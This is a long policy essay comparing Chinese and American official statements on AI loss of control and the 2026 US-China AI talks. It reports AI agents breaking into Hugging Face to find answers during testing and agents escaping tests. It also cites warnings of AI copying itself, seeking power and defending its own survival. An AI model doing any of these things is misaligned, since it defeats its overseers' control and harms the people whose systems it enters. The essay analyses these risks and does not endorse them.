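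By the end of that week, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the same website had published a very different view. Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), compares the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. It explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clips because nobody gave it any other goal. It also cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI gets completely out of control, and the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines.

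Zhong concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. He recommends continuing to develop AI while speeding up its governance. He puts much of the blame on the United States, which he thinks lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety. He also criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation.

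### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

The most alarming official language so far appeared in the journal itself on 16 November 2026. Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), lists risks that cross borders: deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict through a misjudgement. Even more alarming, Qing writes, is that frontier models already show signs of slipping free of human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, Qing adds, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival.

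This describes the mechanism that worries Bengio and Russell. It goes well beyond Xi's "loss of control", which could mean losing control of something as minor as a delivery robot. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, so its editors are unlikely to have included a sentence about human extinction by accident.

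A more cautious reading, which jacquesthibs also mentions, is that the article expresses the journal's own opinion and sets no policy. The byline gives no office or institution. Qing never proposes slowing down, and none of the remedies is specific to an intelligence explosion. Qing asks for red lines but doesn't say what they are. Qing also recommends that countries build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

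The Party's theory press has also carried nearly the opposite view. In June, five months earlier, *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, printed three scholars' essays on AI "for readers' reference". In one of the essays, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), Yang Jianlei (2026) described AI as a tool that extends human abilities and has no consciousness or values of its own. He listed panic about machines replacing humans among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic misjudgement. The contrast suggests that not every article in these journals states Party policy.

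The two readings of the *Qiushi* article are largely compatible. The article shows that a writer can warn of human extinction in one of the Party's most official outlets, which will probably make others more comfortable doing so. But it doesn't instruct any ministry to act. Qing defers to Xi's July speech as the "fundamental" guide and repeats several of its phrases almost word for word, including the one about human control, but the sentence on human survival doesn't come from the speech. There would be stronger evidence of a policy change if Xi used that sentence himself or regulators wrote a rule to address the risk it describes.

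### Why development counts as safety

In the official Chinese view, the passages on sovereignty and equal rights are also about dangers, though Western readers may see them as a distraction from the real ones.

The argument starts from the idea that each state is responsible for order within its own borders. Countries differ in their laws, values and level of development, so each should choose how to govern its own AI. Qing opposes forcing a "single regulatory template" on anyone. The 2023 Initiative extends the principle to companies, which should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they sell AI.

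However, a state can't protect its people if another state can switch off the technology they depend on. Yang admits that China still relies on others for the high-end chips used to train AI, and that foreign companies dominate the main software frameworks. An official who thinks this way would see a chip embargo as a threat to China's safety, much like a cyberattack. This view also helps explain the Party's saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The *Qiushi* website's commentator was more balanced, saying that "stability without speed is stagnation, and speed without stability is recklessness."

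So rules that slow everyone down are unfair to whoever is behind. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing, a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large AI models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the venture capital. If everyone stopped developing AI today, those shares would stay roughly the same. A government with almost no AI industry has good reason to dislike that, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

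The argument works less well for China itself, which has some of the world's best models. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, finds Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world increasingly strained. She also doubts that Beijing would apply its principle of AI sovereignty consistently. Taiwan is using its own government data to build a language model in traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

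Qing stresses that AI risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. If that's true of an intelligence explosion, each state's right to choose its own rules is a larger problem, because one careless state could endanger all the others. Qing comes close to acknowledging this, and proposes that states make their rules compatible and keep talking. That might be enough for labelling deepfakes, but probably not for a danger that requires one government to check what is happening inside another's laboratories.

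Beijing has made sovereignty a principle of AI governance, and any agreement on inspections would have to work around that principle. American officials are also reluctant to accept foreign limits on their laboratories.

### Warnings as a way to hold China back

In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's essay as "fearmongering," but other official and state-media responses that month were more mixed.

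Global Times, a nationalist Party newspaper, reported warnings by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The version translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, opens by summarizing an American news story without ridicule. But the newspaper also attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI down as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

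The Straits Times reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, seriously endanger China's essential computer systems. He was concerned about powerful AI in American hands and wanted China to strengthen its own AI security.

A commentary in Beijing Youth Daily that month was the most dismissive of the four, though its author doesn't write as an official. Yu Yongjie (2026), in *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The people to fear most are those holding the 'lethal weapon'"), argues that technology has never ended the world and that people cause disasters. He thinks Westerners fear AI because private companies control it and nobody can restrain them. Chinese people are calmer, in his view, because they expect the state to correct any force that harms society. Even so, he writes that one can't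 lightly dismiss the anxiety as groundless.

Yu has a point about companies, and many Western critics would agree with him. But his argument assumes that the people in charge can control the technology if they choose to, which the worried scientists doubt. A strong state could order a laboratory to stop, but it would be no better off than a weak one if the system had already stopped obeying its operators.

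The officials have some reason to be suspicious. Amodei's essay also called for tighter limits on chip exports to China, so a Chinese reader could hardly separate his fear of AI from his wish to keep America ahead. But officials who see a warning as a tactic may also discount the evidence behind it, and most known cases of agents breaking out of tests come from the American companies that Beijing suspects.

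### What each kind of text can order

Chinese official texts differ greatly in what they require and of whom, but quotations from them often appear side by side as if they had the same weight.

| Kind of text | Example | Force | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Third Plenum, July 2024 | Ministries have to act on it | Orders oversight of AI safety, names no danger |
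| Leader's speech | Xi, July 2026 | Sets the direction for officials | Calls for measures to prevent it |
| Diplomatic text | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | States China's position to other countries | Asks developers to keep AI under human control |
| Party journal | *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Shows officials what ideas are acceptable | Warns of a threat to human survival |
| Technical framework | TC260, 2024 and 2025 | Advice that later standards can draw on | Describes how it might happen |
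| Regulators' guidelines | AI agents, May 2026 | Instructions to developers | Asks for better ways to block and recover from bad behaviour |
| Binding rule | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Companies can face penalties | Doesn't mention it |

The most alarming language is in non-binding texts. The 2023 generative AI measures, which are binding, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and deal with illegal content. Some services must also pass a security assessment. The measures don't address models that resist their operators.

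This may be partly because of how China makes rules. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each technology or use as problems appear. In 2026 they introduced or began to apply rules on agents, AI companions and the labelling of AI-generated content. This approach is better suited to harms that have already occurred somewhere than to those that haven't, such as an intelligence explosion.

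The guidelines on agents come closest to requiring developers to guard against loss of control. The Straits Times reports that they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. They say developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. These measures would help against an agent that deletes a company's files, and some would also help against a much more capable system. But the guidelines don't set a minimum level of safety that a model must meet before release.

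Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies can release. If she is right, the speech will matter much more than its vague wording suggests, because officials will turn it into rules that companies must follow.

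### American and Chinese statements side by side

In 2024, Wasil and Durgin made the main attempt to compare statements by officials and experts in China and the United States. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", adding terms as they found them. They favoured senior academics, people at leading AI companies, officials and those likely to advise officials. For the United States, they concentrated on policymakers and testimony to bodies such as Congress. They used existing English translations of Chinese statements where they could, and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the rest.

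They found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. One of their Chinese examples is Fang Binxing, who is an engineer often called the father of China's internet censorship system, not a Western-style safety campaigner. In 2020, well before ChatGPT, he published a warning that AI systems which came to defend their own "right to survive" could fight humans and bring disaster.

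The main observed difference was that Chinese texts treated subversive or "unhealthy" output as a safety problem, while the collected American statements did not. The American statements said more about a national AI safety institute and its work on international standards. China had no such institute at the time.

The study describes its method as subjective and not systematic. It uses only public statements and does not try to describe debates about how likely the risks are.

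The study's quotations also come from different kinds of people in each country. The section on Chinese views of safety has seven quotations. Four are from scientists, and three are from the same document by TC260, a Chinese standards committee. Only one of those three is about deception or self-replication. The American section has five quotations, three from members of Congress and one from Bengio, who works in Canada. The study is decent evidence that some scientists in both countries described similar dangers, but for officials it compares elected American politicians with a single passage from TC260.

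A repeat of the study today would have much better Chinese material, including Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article. The American side would be harder to summarise, because the president has derided efforts to constrain AI while some members of Congress remain worried. China's public record looks more consistent, but this is weak evidence of how many Chinese officials are privately worried, because they rarely contradict their leader in public.

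## How scientists' warnings reach officials

Some Chinese scientists described AI escaping human control years before Chinese officials did. The scientists may have persuaded the officials, or the officials may have had their own reasons for adopting similar language. If the scientists did persuade them, a statement signed by Andrew Yao is an early sign of what Beijing might do, but if not, it is mostly evidence of Yao's own views.

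### Access to the leadership

Some of the worried scientists have access to powerful people. Gao Wen sits on several high-level bodies that advise the government on science and technology. Sheehan noted in 2024 that Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Party. Zeng Yi belongs to a national committee on AI governance, and Xi sent Yao a public letter in 2024 praising his scientific work.

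Gao's session took place in October 2018, three years before he co-wrote the paper that called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion. It is not publicly known whether he raised that danger with the Politburo.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how outside advice can become law. When a problem appears, such as a new kind of chatbot, Party ideology shapes how officials understand it. Scholars, companies and journalists argue about remedies, and ministries write the rules, often with scholars' help. Ideas can move back and forth between these stages. Xi sets the general direction, but Sheehan saw no sign by 2023 that Xi was dictating AI rules in detail, which left outsiders some room to influence them.

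Some of China's AI rules reflect the work of people outside government. Academics and journalists documented the dangerous conditions that algorithms created for food-delivery workers, and regulators added protections for these workers to their 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. The technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as an innocuous name for deepfakes, and regulators used the term in the title of their 2022 rules.

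These successes show that outsiders can influence Chinese regulation, but superintelligence is a harder case. The public could already see what was happening to delivery workers, and protecting them didn't slow China in its race with the United States.

Timing alone is also poor evidence of influence. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao warned, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." About two weeks later, the Third Plenum promised oversight of AI safety. Party staff spend months drafting such a decision, so Yao's speech is very unlikely to have caused it, though his earlier talks might have contributed.

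### Tracing one phrase

The call to keep AI under human control offers a better test, because the wording survives in several documents.

| Date | Who used it | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Xi Jinping | AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable" | Leader's instruction |
| June 2019 | The science ministry's expert committee | "secure/safe and controllable" | Advice |
| September 2021 | The same committee, chaired by Xue Lan | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Advice |
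| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | China's diplomatic position |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Leader's speech |

The 2021 and 2023 clauses are identical in Chinese, so whoever drafted the Initiative probably drew on the committee's norms or something based on them. If so, a committee with only advisory power supplied a phrase that China's leader later used before an international audience.

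But officials can copy a phrase without sharing the worry behind it, and the committee may not have been thinking mainly of superintelligence. In the 2021 norms, the clause comes after people's rights to refuse an AI service, stop using it and shut the system down. This sounds more like consumer protection than concern about an intelligence explosion.

The committee and the diplomats may also have drawn on the same foreign sources. Sheehan found that Chinese policy analysts were following the debate over the European Union's AI Act and hoped to learn from it. Human oversight of AI was a common theme in that debate, so a Chinese official could have picked up the idea there rather than from a Chinese scientist.

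The Party's general interest in control is probably the most serious rival explanation. Sheehan judged that the overriding goal of China's AI rules was to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, particularly its control of information. Xi had also asked for "controllable" AI before the committee wrote anything, so Xue and his colleagues may have turned Xi's word into a principle that Xi then adopted. This would explain why officials liked the phrase, but not why "controllable", which could mean controllable by the state, became "under human control".

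Diplomacy may have mattered too. Beijing published the Initiative about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, when it feared being excluded from international rule-making, and it gave up nothing by including a sentence about human control. Sheehan had called global leadership in AI governance only a "nice-to-have" for China, but he was explaining domestic regulations, whereas Beijing wrote the Initiative largely for foreigners.

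An example with invented numbers shows how little the phrase can settle. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that officials would use it if scientists had persuaded them, and a 60 per cent chance if they had other reasons. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of persuasion at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent

which is barely more than the 50 per cent they started with.

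More specific borrowings are better evidence. The standards committee TC260 wrote in 2024 that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. Officials who merely wanted obedient technology would have had little reason to write that. If they had a 10 per cent chance of writing such a passage, and officials influenced by the warnings had a 50 per cent chance, the same calculation would give an 83 per cent probability of influence. Someone at TC260 had evidently absorbed safety researchers' arguments, though perhaps from Western papers rather than from Yao or Gao.

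### Whom CnAISDA speaks to

In February 2025 several of the worried scientists got their own organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark's comments prompted several Chinese panellists to say they would like an institute too.

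Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. At the United Nations that September, Zeng showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA finally launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and research institutes under the industry ministry. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leading figures. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has championed it in public, although its website did not mention her. She says the government supports CnAISDA, but the exact relationship between the two is unclear.

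CnAISDA has very little capacity of its own. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues had found no separate staff, research teams or budget, and CnAISDA did not appear to have any role in testing models. Britain's institute, by contrast, began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) seems to exist mainly to represent China abroad. In mid-2025 its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think its members are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions.

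CnAISDA may bring scientists' concerns to Chinese leaders. A document from its launch proposed agreeing on warning thresholds for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. Two months later, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that people around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership.

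They may be right, but the Politburo's staff may instead have applied their usual vocabulary for disasters to AI. In 2024 the Third Plenum had already asked for monitoring, early warning and risk prevention in biosafety.

Singer and colleagues proposed watching the World AI Conference in July 2025 to see how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The early result was weak. China's action plan that month contained little about safety, and companies may not have been asked to sign the pledge that appeared under CnAISDA's name. Xi talked about loss of control at the conference a year later, but no public evidence links his remarks to CnAISDA.

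The association's leaders had ways to reach officials before it existed. Any effect it has inside China will probably come from raising the leaders' standing, as Singer and colleagues also expect.

### Western governments and their scientists

Western governments do not reliably follow their leading scientists either. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded the executive order behind much of the previous administration's AI policy. Three weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The founding director of the American AI Safety Institute resigned, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its functions.

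None of this followed a change of mind among the worried scientists. Stuart Russell signed the call to prohibit superintelligence that October.

American policy shifted in 2026 after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a former official who had urged the incoming Trump team to keep talking to China about AI and found little interest. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he said. The model seems to have influenced the White House more than scientists' years of warnings about misuse.

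In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that they focus particularly on cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. They also promote testing of frontier models. These policies are much closer to what the scientists wanted than the policy of early 2025, but still far from Russell's demand. In November Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

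Britain has gone further on testing. Its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, checks models for dangerous abilities. The name change would be hard to express in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the British scientist who then led Google DeepMind, still thought that "urgent action is needed to address risks" on the way to AGI.

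Chinese leaders now sound more like their country's worried scientists than Trump sounds like Russell. The governments differ less in what they have done. Yao, Bengio and Russell all signed the call for a conditional prohibition, but China, the United States and Britain have not adopted one. A gap between scientists and officials in China therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to China.

### The talks of 2026

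The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of July 2026. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration.

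Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). According to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the White House had not yet confirmed it, although a senior American official had told reporters before the trip that the administration wanted a communication channel.

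The first round of US-China talks on AI took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sources told Reuters that the American side had planned for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead it, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Roytburg pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

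Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments published nearly matching accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same details as the Chinese account.

| Meeting in 2026 | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | An official says beforehand that the White House wants a channel |
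| Washington, September | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next round in November; a channel for AI incidents | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next round by November; a channel for SI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi calls for cooperation on safety | Trump reports agreement on minimal guardrails; Bessent reports agreement on military AI |

The American name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The name does not show that the governments plan to discuss machines that surpass humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

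When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed that at least some basic AI guardrails would be good. He also admitted that they had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as taking nearly opposite positions on international rules.

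Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, if Beijing describes it the same way. But it concerns who may order an attack. Humans could make every such decision and still be unable to stop an AI system that resists shutdown, the loss of control that Yao and Bengio fear.

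### Political obstacles or different risks

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks the main obstacles to cooperation are now "less technical than political". Her argument is strongest on misuse by terrorists and criminals. Experts from both countries already discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons at IDAIS and in other unofficial talks. She thinks the governments don't trust each other enough to act on those discussions.

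Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments make policy and handle crises. She wants more systematic links between these experts and governments, regular meetings of a joint technical group, and named contacts in each government for AI emergencies. Her Center for International Security and Strategy has argued that unofficial talks can build a consensus among experts that later supports official talks.

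Xiao asked both governments to avoid imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Such moves don't always stop talks, since the leaders met anyway, but they give Chinese officials another reason to doubt American motives. Xiao also faults Beijing for not publicly setting out what it wanted from the dialogue.

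Other observers doubt that the governments are discussing the same problem. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that in the earlier talks China treated AI partly as a way to stabilise relations, much as it had treated climate change, while the American side treated it as a matter of national security and technology governance. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a "mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials.

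Chinese and American views of the talks still differ. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China's foreign ministry describes the new dialogue as part of a relationship of "strategic stability" and says the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value the talks partly for what they might reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Before the September round, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the delegations to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier model".

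Each government also sees the other's AI as part of the danger. Bessent has said America's technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China's minister of state security has said much the same about American models. A shared fear of powerful AI can therefore make the two countries compete harder.

Xiao is probably right about the scientists, who can already write detailed joint proposals on misuse by terrorists, but the sceptics are probably right about the governments, especially on loss of control. Governments will have to confront this difference when they use the new incident channel. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, officials would have to decide quickly whether to treat it as an accident or an attack.
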